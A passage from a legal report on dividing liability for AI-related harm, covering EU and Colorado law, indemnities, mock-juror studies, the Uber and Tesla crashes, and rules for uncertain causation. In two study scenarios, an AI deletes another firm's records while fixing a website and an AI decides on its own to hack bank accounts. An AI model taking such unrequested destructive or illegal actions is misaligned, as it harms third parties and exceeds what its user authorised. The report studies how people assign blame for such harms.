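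Article 14 lets a firm that has paid pursue the others liable under the directive, subject to national law. Here, that means only the insolvent pump maker. The supplier's claim against the hospital would depend entirely on national contribution rules. If those rules followed the jury's percentages, the supplier would recover €450,000 and bear the other €450,000, made up of its own share and the pump maker's.

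The hospital is outside the directive because it only used the product and didn't make or supply it. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the same distinction under the old directive in *Dutrueux* (2011). Agence Europe's *Hospital care outside EU defective products liability rules* recounts that a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a patient during surgery at Besançon's university hospital in 2000. French law made public hospitals pay for such injuries even without fault. The court held that a hospital treating a patient is providing a service, so the directive neither made the hospital liable nor prevented France from doing so. The court added, in a passage Mondaq quotes, that the hospital must have a legal way to bring the producer's liability into the case.

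Unless a country has a no-fault rule like the French one, the patient has to prove that the hospital was negligent. A hospital can lose this protection by becoming a manufacturer, which happens if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Retraining the language model on the hospital's own protocols without the supplier's consent might qualify. Turning off an alarm with a switch that the maker provided probably would not, because the maker should already have considered that in its risk assessment.

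Article 12 also has an exception for small software firms. Suppose the dosing software's maker bought its language model from a start-up and agreed in the contract not to seek recourse. If the start-up was a micro or small enterprise when it released the model, the maker can't recover from it, even if the start-up has since grown. The patient can still sue the start-up directly. The recitals justify the exception as support for innovation and note that the maker of the whole product is liable anyway. The exception also gives the start-up less reason to test its model, although the maker can insist on testing before signing.

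### Contracts and indemnities

In the United States too, a contract between the hospital and the supplier can change who ultimately pays without affecting the patient, who never signed it. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. A cap limits what one party can recover from the other. The table shows how these terms would change the outcome after the patient recovers $900,000 under joint and several liability.

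| Term in the contract | Hospital finally bears | Supplier finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| None | $540,000 | $360,000 |
| Supplier's liability to the hospital capped at $100,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the supplier | $900,000 | $0 |
| Supplier indemnifies the hospital | $0 | $900,000 |

These figures hold only if a court would enforce each term as written. Many American courts enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence only if the wording clearly covers it. The supplier's promise to cover "errors in the software" might therefore not extend to the alarm. An indemnity also depends on the firm's ability to pay. If the insolvent pump maker had promised to cover the hospital's losses, the hospital would be no better off, unless it had also required the pump maker to carry insurance.

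Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between deployer and developer largely to contract law, reasoning that both are usually companies and can negotiate. That is reasonable for a hospital group and a software firm of similar size, but a small clinic that buys access to a leading model will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. If those terms put all the risk on the clinic, the developer has less financial reason to retrain the model, even though no one else can.

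Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's earlier AI act, restricts these terms for discrimination claims over consequential decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system materially influenced. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Courts must divide liability for these claims between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The act creates no new joint and several liability but preserves any that existing law allows.

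A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose an employer screens applicants with software sold for that purpose, and a court assigns 60% of the fault for discrimination to the developer and 40% to the employer. A contract that made the employer cover the developer's 60% would be void. If the developer had sold the software only for scheduling shifts, it would not be liable under this rule. It could also enforce an indemnity from the employer, provided it had met the act's separate duties for developers.

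Both companies may insure themselves, so the act doesn't require either to pay its share from its own funds. An insurer can at least charge a careless developer more, whereas an indemnity in standard terms costs the developer nothing. The rule concerns discrimination, so it wouldn't apply to the infusion overdose.

### Jurors who blame the AI system

All these calculations start from the percentages the jury assigns, and it can't assign one to an AI system. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested where jurors put the blame they would otherwise have given to the AI. They recruited 199 American adults online, and each judged two of four invented accidents. Every accident caused a $100,000 loss.

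| Scenario | What happened | Judgments that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and a scammer used a recording to get money from the influencer's husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI-written diet and, on the friend's own advice, also fasted | 9.5% |
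| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's novel to an AI system, which trained on it and later reproduced passages for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI system, asked to fix a slow website, deleted another business's records from a shared server | 37.1% |

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned which liability rules applied and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

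Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both scenarios, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system at least once. They did so in 97 of 389 judgments. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the records "without checking with anyone first". Participants who attributed more self-control or feeling to the AI systems they used in daily life were barely more likely to blame the one in the scenarios.

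When the AI system was no longer an option, its share often went to the victim or the user. How often depends on what counts as a neutral result. Three participants began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript and then revised it differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
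| Second participant, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI system's 15% share to its deployer. The second divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, so each share rose a little. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's.

If the deployer should absorb the AI system's whole share, the second and third participants both shifted blame to people who should not have received it. By that standard, participants wrongly shifted blame in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), with 23 shifting it to the victim alone, 31 to the user alone and 17 to both. If everyone's share may instead be scaled up in proportion, only the third participant shifted blame wrongly, and the count falls to 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The second count excludes two judgments that gave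 the AI system 100%, because no one else had a share to scale up.

Nguyen and colleagues give reasons for the first standard but don't commit to it. An employer is liable for an employee's whole share of fault, and a manufacturer may be liable for its product. The second standard is the safer measure of jurors' behaviour because it doesn't assume an answer to the legal question. Even the 27% may include some ordinary changes of mind, since the experiment had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI system still available.

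For a victim, the difference can be expensive. The third participant's revision would reduce the author's award from $90,000 to $75,000 under comparative fault.

The experiment also gives some idea of how reliable such percentages are. Participants had answered whether each party caused the harm, ought to have prevented it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, a party that scored worse on these questions received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When two parties had received identical answers, their shares should have been similar, but they were within ten points of each other in only 37% of cases. Participants were fairly consistent about who was more at fault but much less consistent about how much, so a rule that depends on whether the hospital has 50% or 51% of the fault relies on the less reliable judgment.

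### Whether thresholds change the verdict

Jurors who know that one percentage point can determine whether the victim is paid might adjust their findings to get the result they want. In the third phase, two-thirds of participants each learned one of four rules with such a threshold: contributory negligence, a 50% bar on the victim's claim, joint and several liability, or joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. The others learned rules without thresholds.

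After learning a rule with a threshold, participants moved their findings across it in only 10 of 258 judgments, nine times in the victim's favour. Participants in the comparison group, who didn't know about the thresholds, crossed one in 3 of 131 judgments. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone. Together, they raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

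None of those who did cross mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming, without support in the scenario, that the company had told the user the manuscript would be safe. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. A judge who read only the reasons could not have told what prompted these changes.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states with several liability should make an exception for generative AI. When two or more parties carelessly deploy or use such a system and together cause a single injury, each should be jointly and severally liable. Otherwise, damages may go unpaid when blame shifts from the AI system to the user, who often has less money than the deployer. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

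The experiment supports one part of this proposal quite well. Participants who learned about joint and several liability rarely did what critics might fear jurors would do, which is invent a little fault for a blameless company so that it has to pay for everyone. In 58 of their 68 judgments, they had initially assigned the deployer no fault, and they raised only two of those 58 above zero after learning the rule.

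The rest of the argument depends more on the older question of who should bear the risk of insolvency. The exception would raise the infusion patient's award from $750,000 to $900,000 because the pump maker is bankrupt, whether or not any juror had blamed the model. It would not help a victim who was assigned the AI system's share of the blame, which happened without any shift to the user in 23 of the 97 judgments. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the exception could burden small deployers and slow them down.

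The participants were not typical jurors. All had a bachelor's degree and experience with online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey quit before finishing. Each participant read a paragraph alone, without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. In every scenario, one company had both developed and deployed the AI system, so the results can't show how jurors would divide fault between a hospital and its supplier.

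### How the description of the pipeline affects blame

An earlier study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), did separate some of these roles. It consisted of five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it caused the loss, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

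| Version of the story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request for money | 51 | 80 | – |
| Explicit order to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | – |
| Vague request, and the developer had not tested the system properly | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Explicit order, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Vague request to a system described as two components | 25 | 69 (language model), 78 (tool that acts) | – |

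Ratings depended heavily on who chose the harmful means. Participants rated the AI system higher when it decided to hack and the user higher when the user ordered it. They still judged people more harshly than AI systems. When the roles were reversed, a person who decided to hack after a vague suggestion from an AI system scored about 92, compared with 80 for an AI system that made the same choice.

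Adding a careless developer to the vague request lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38 but did not significantly change the AI system's. Describing the system as a language model and a separate tool halved the user's rating, although the user had done the same thing. If jurors react similarly, a nurse's lawyer has good reason to describe each component of the pipeline separately, while a supplier's lawyer has good reason to describe the pipeline as a single piece of software.

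The high ratings for developers don't show that people would blame a careful developer, because the developer in both stories had plainly done something wrong. The version with poor testing also mentioned that the user had left the system running unsupervised, so differences from the basic story may not be due to the testing alone. All five experiments used variations on one bank hack, and Carro and Lagnado warn that the results may not generalise to other settings or countries. Their participants also didn't have to divide any money. A juror can rate the user, the model and the developer all as strong causes, but has only 100 percentage points to divide among the parties that can pay.

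## Car crashes in which both driver and automation failed

In two fatal crashes, in Arizona in 2018 and Florida in 2019, a distracted driver failed to stop a car that was partly or wholly driving itself. Both crashes left detailed records of what the automation detected and what the driver was doing. A criminal court convicted the Arizona driver, and a civil jury in the Florida case ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million.

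### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

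| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
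| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The system recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which was a perception error. But the sensors tracked her position throughout, and that record alone showed someone crossing the road. The software couldn't use the record because it discarded an object's history whenever the classification changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had chosen these rules, so this part of the failure was a design fault.

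Another design choice delayed the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, or a very sudden increase in braking. In an emergency, the system waited one second to check the hazard and give the driver time to act, but it didn't alert the driver. Uber intended this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system only sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

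The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. If the system had braked fully at that moment and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to take effect, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 19 mph instead of 39. Removing only the one-second pause would have left the impact speed above 30 mph, because the software also limited how hard and how suddenly the system could brake.

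Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the braking system could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result, but in an independent test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on during self-driving.

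### The driver and the company behind her

Vasquez, the last human check, looked down towards the centre console 23 times in the roughly three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time.

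Herzberg becomes visible in the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and still prevent the crash. Vasquez's inattention was therefore a but-for cause, and Uber's disabling of Volvo's braking probably was too.

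Uber should have expected drivers to lose attention. The NTSB describes "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Although Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in the preceding months, the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. Pedestrians crossing mid-road were equally foreseeable, and Uber trained its drivers to watch for them, but it didn't design its software to account for them.

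### The Board's findings and the prosecution

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's limited oversight of testing. Herzberg's blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair judgment. These findings were not a legal verdict, because the NTSB doesn't assign fault and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

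In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), declined to charge Uber, finding "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk gave no reason in the one-page letter, but recommended that police get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil court divided responsibility for her death either.

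Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

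### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

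McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. They claimed that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings and that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for, it didn't monitor the driver's attention closely enough, and its automatic braking ignored obstacles outside the car's lane. They also used Elon Musk's public statements to argue that Tesla had exaggerated what the system could do. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, notes that the judge dismissed a manufacturing defect claim before trial, which left the design at the centre of the case.

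Tesla blamed McGee alone. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) emphasised that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that none had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because General Motors had already been selling a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Two of the three proposed features were therefore plainly feasible. Tesla's argument about causation is harder to answer. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road or reached for the phone anyway, and replaying the car's software could not show which.

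### How the crash data reappeared

The most important record was a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server's copy.

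About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer, but the hacker refused because starting it could trigger an update and overwrite the evidence. He found the data within minutes in a forensic copy, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then said that it had the data on its servers.

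Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the snapshot, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for recovering the data. Without a finding of intent, she could not impose the most severe penalties for lost evidence, but jurors still heard how Tesla had handled the data.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet had planned a path straight through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs argued that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed McGee had plenty of time to react. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds and needs about 140 feet to stop even with hard braking. A warning at first detection would therefore have come too late for McGee to stop, although automatic braking could have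 made the impact much slower. Tesla's argument depends on how far ahead an attentive driver could have seen the end of the road.

In its motion, Tesla blames the data dispute, among other things, for turning jurors against it. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably affected the verdict significantly. That effect can't be verified from the verdict itself, but the plaintiffs had been preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. Its recovery gave them direct evidence of what Autopilot had detected and a story about concealment.

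### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). Compensatory damages totaled $129 million, according to Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the portion Tesla owes.

| | Full loss | Tesla owes |
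|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| **Total** | | **$242.6 million** |

Tesla pays only its own share of the compensatory damages, because Florida generally applies several liability. Under joint and several liability, it could have owed all $129 million. The jury did not reduce the punitive damages for McGee's fault, because those damages punish Tesla's own conduct. They make up more than four-fifths of the total Tesla owes.

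Florida law generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla contends that the cap should be based on its own share of the compensatory damages. That would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million loss would be $387 million, which is more than the award. Tesla also argued that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount of its compensatory share. Its main argument was that it owed no punitive damages, because a Florida appeals court had rejected them earlier in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. Before trial, Judge Bloom had distinguished *Banner* because it appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have avoided it.

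In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) notes that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. Business groups filed in support of Tesla the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending.

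### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person operating an automated system can absorb blame in the same way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The idea resembles the "liability sink" described earlier, but it covers moral blame as well as legal liability.

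The criminal outcome in Tempe fits Elish's idea quite well. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking, removed the second employee and rarely checked the cameras. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to the system's alert, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez had control of the car and several seconds to act, and she was looking down. Because she was at fault herself, the case supports Elish mainly in that Uber was not prosecuted.

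*Benavides* fits less well because blaming the driver, McGee, has not so far protected Tesla from the consequences. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility, but Tesla must pay far more than its third of the loss. The verdict may be unusual. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla had won two earlier trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases.

The kind of proceeding explains part of the difference. A civil jury can assign 67% of the fault to a driver and 33% to a company, whereas a criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty. Vasquez's lawyers could raise Uber's failures when asking for a lighter sentence, but the judge could not shift any of the guilt to Uber. A moral crumple zone is therefore more likely when prosecutors charge only the driver. Prosecutors also charged only the driver after a 2019 Tesla crash in California that killed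 two people, in what NPR describes as probably the first felony case against a motorist using partial automation.

### What vehicle recorders must store

Investigators have often depended on the manufacturer to read a car's data. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that the car stored its data in a format that only Tesla could access. Newer rules require some vehicles to record who or what was driving, but these rules differ in what else they cover.

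| Rule | Vehicles covered | What the vehicle must store |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping, which drives without constant supervision | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 63a | Cars with highly or fully automated driving | Time and position when control passed between driver and system, when the system asked the driver to take over, and when a fault occurred |
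| California Vehicle Code, section 38750 | Autonomous vehicles, excluding driver assistance | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, which must be kept for three years |
| US federal rules, Part 563 | Cars whose makers choose to fit an event data recorder | Speed, braking and accelerator or throttle position in the last seconds before a crash |

The EU requires event data recorders in all new cars, under technical rules in UN Regulation 160. China also requires recorders in new automated vehicles. In the United States, the federal road safety agency adopted a rule in 2024 to extend pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20, with compliance due later.

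A recorder that meets only the UN or German rule would have shown that Uber's system was driving until Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not the changing classifications or the suppressed braking. California's rule would preserve the sensor data, but it doesn't expressly require a record of how the system interpreted that data.

The gap is wider for driver assistance. The first three rules in the table would not cover Autopilot, because the human driver remains in charge. A recorder under the federal rules would show McGee's speed and his foot on the accelerator, which helped Tesla, but not the camera detections the plaintiffs needed. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its data and that he could not recover a similar snapshot today.

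### Why crashes are easier to attribute

A crash happens at a known time and place, so investigators can align the camera, steering, braking and phone records to a fraction of a second. They can also use physics to test how a different choice would have changed the outcome, because a test track can reproduce the speed, braking force and road conditions that determine stopping distance. No comparable test exists for a chatbot's effect on a distressed user.

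The parties' roles are also clearer than in the infusion. Traffic law requires drivers to watch the road, and Arizona specifically forbids watching video while driving. Uber and Tesla each built the automation and decided how it would operate, so neither case required dividing responsibility among a developer, a software maker and a deployer. In Tempe, an independent agency with access to the company's data did the technical work, whereas the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to find a hacker to do it.

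These advantages help more with establishing what happened than with dividing responsibility. The Florida jury could not have derived Tesla's 33% share, rather than 20% or 50%, from any measurement of speed or braking. The advantages also depend on the data surviving. Without the chip that police had kept in storage for five years, the Benavides family would have had no record of what Autopilot detected.

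## Deciding who pays when the cause cannot be established

Suppose an infusion patient receives twice the ordered dose and suffers a $1,000,000 loss. The AI supplier has deleted its logs, someone has thrown away the drug bag, and the pump has overwritten its memory. From the remaining evidence, an expert estimates a 45% chance that the supplier's AI system doubled the dose, a 35% chance that the hospital's pharmacy mixed the drug at twice the labelled strength, and a 20% chance that a fault made the pump run too fast. Exactly one of these happened, and the party responsible for it would be liable if the patient could prove it.

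Where the patient must show that a defendant more likely than not caused the overdose, the claims against all three fail, because the supplier is 45% likely to have caused it, the hospital 35% and the pump maker 20%. Each ruling is probably correct, but one of the three did cause the overdose and pays nothing.

The same standard gives poor incentives when such accidents recur. If there is a 45% chance that the supplier caused each accident, it would cause about 45 out of 100 and pay for none. If the chance were 55%, it would pay for all 100. A supplier just below the threshold also has a reason not to keep better records.

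### The same overdose under different rules

| Rule | Supplier pays | Hospital pays | Pump maker pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss stays with the victim | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Presumption of causation against the supplier, not rebutted | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability for harm the AI system causes | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Strict liability for the hospital as operator | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
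| Liability in proportion to probability | $450,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Reversed burden, and nobody can clear itself | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Pooled fund | A levy | A levy | A levy | $0 |

Leaving the loss with the patient requires the least work from courts, but it encourages care only from the patient, who can do the least to prevent an overdose.

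A presumption encourages a supplier to keep its logs, because it will need them to defend itself. But the presumption may still not help this patient. If the supplier can rebut it on the ordinary civil standard, it need only point to the 55% chance that something else was to blame. The presumption also has to cover the fact that the patient can't prove. Hilbert proposes presuming a defect when an AI system causes harm of a foreseeable kind. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That would help someone who knows that the system caused the harm but can't find the flaw, whereas this patient doesn't know whether the system caused it. The EU's product liability directive goes further, since its presumptions can extend to causation.

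Strict liability for the supplier has the same limitation, because the patient would still have to prove that the AI system caused the overdose. Strict liability helps only if it covers an activity broad enough to include every likely cause.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, proposes something close to this for high-risk AI systems. A single operator would owe the victim full compensation. The operator is whoever controls the system and benefits from offering a product or service through it, usually the last party to deal with the victim, which here is the hospital. Only an event beyond anyone's control, or possibly the victim's total recklessness, would excuse the operator. The law would still have to specify whether harm from a faulty pump counts as harm from the AI system's operation.

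The hospital could then try to recover its money from the supplier or the pump maker. Bertolini notes that an operator can combine many similar claims into one action, which a single patient can't do. But the same evidence would be missing here, so the hospital would probably have to absorb the whole loss. That is hard on a hospital whose pharmacy may have done nothing wrong, but it would encourage the hospital to keep its own records and to buy only from suppliers that keep theirs.

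If each party is liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, then over many accidents it pays for about as much harm as it causes. Courts have tried versions of this rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had been injured by a drug her mother had taken, and nobody could tell which company had made it. The California Supreme Court let her recover from the drug's manufacturers according to their market shares. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the House of Lords divided liability for mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, among employers according to how much each had raised the risk. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months. Under the ruling, victims would have had to trace every employer and would have lost the shares of those that were insolvent.

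The infusion patient would similarly have to sue three parties and pay experts to argue over whether the supplier's probability was 45% or 30%, a difference worth $150,000. Courts would also need to set a minimum probability for liability, or a firm with a 2% chance of being responsible could face a claim in every accident.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The standard example of a reversed burden of proof is *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet hadn't come from his gun, and held both liable because neither could.

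Bertolini argues that most AI accidents differ from the hunters' case. His example is a driver with an AI-controlled artificial arm who steers off the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have maintained it badly. Bertolini compares this to not knowing whether the victim in the woods was shot, attacked by a wolf or hit by a falling branch. It was fair to make the hunters bear the uncertainty because both had been careless, but in the infusion case two of the three parties may have done nothing wrong.

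A second problem is that the supplier, the hospital and the pump maker would all clear themselves if each had only to show that it was probably innocent. A reversed burden therefore helps the patient only if the law demands specific evidence, such as a test of the pump soon after the accident. All three would then have a strong reason to keep records, but an innocent firm that had lost its records might pay for someone else's mistake.

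Hilbert takes a reversed burden of proof from the Superfund law of 1980, which governs the clean-up of polluted sites in the US. He describes each contributor as liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. The law can be harsher, because a company in one of its listed categories, such as a site's owner, may owe the whole cost unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railway companies were held liable for only part of the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. They had owned 19% of the site's area and leased that land to the polluter for 45% of the time the polluter operated at the site. Chemicals spilled on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up. The trial court multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised the companies' share to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme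 Court accepted that share.

That method suits pollution because several parties can add to it. An AI supply chain might be similar when one firm's data, another's training and a third's instructions all contributed to an output, though it has no obvious equivalent of acreage. The overdose had a single cause, so there is no physical contribution to measure.

### Paying from a common fund

A fund can compensate the patient without anyone deciding which of the three causes was responsible. Hilbert points to the American vaccine injury programme, which is funded by an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. If a listed injury appears within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine was responsible.

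A similar levy on AI-calculated infusions could be small. The invented hospital described earlier gives 50,000 infusions a year and still overdoses one patient despite reasonable care. A levy of $8 per infusion would cover a $400,000 loss. The fund would compensate that patient, who has no negligence claim.

The disadvantage of a flat levy is that it charges a careful supplier as much as a careless one. A fund could charge more to suppliers whose products are involved in more accidents, even if the cause of each accident is unknown. But suppliers to hospitals with sicker patients would then pay more through no fault of their own.

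The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Hilbert also cites, offers a partial solution from nuclear power. It requires each American reactor operator to carry its own insurance. If the damages from an accident exceed that cover, every operator has to contribute, so each has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The few companies that train leading AI models could plausibly watch one another in this way, but thousands of hospitals and small software firms could not.

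Funds still need a rule for who qualifies. The American programme for nuclear weapons workers pays for a cancer if radiation was at least as likely as not to have caused it. It uses the upper end of the estimated probability range, which resolves statistical uncertainty in the worker's favour. A cancer with a best estimate of 45% could therefore qualify if the range extended to 50%. A fund for AI injuries could do the same, or it could cover infusion injuries from any cause.

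### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

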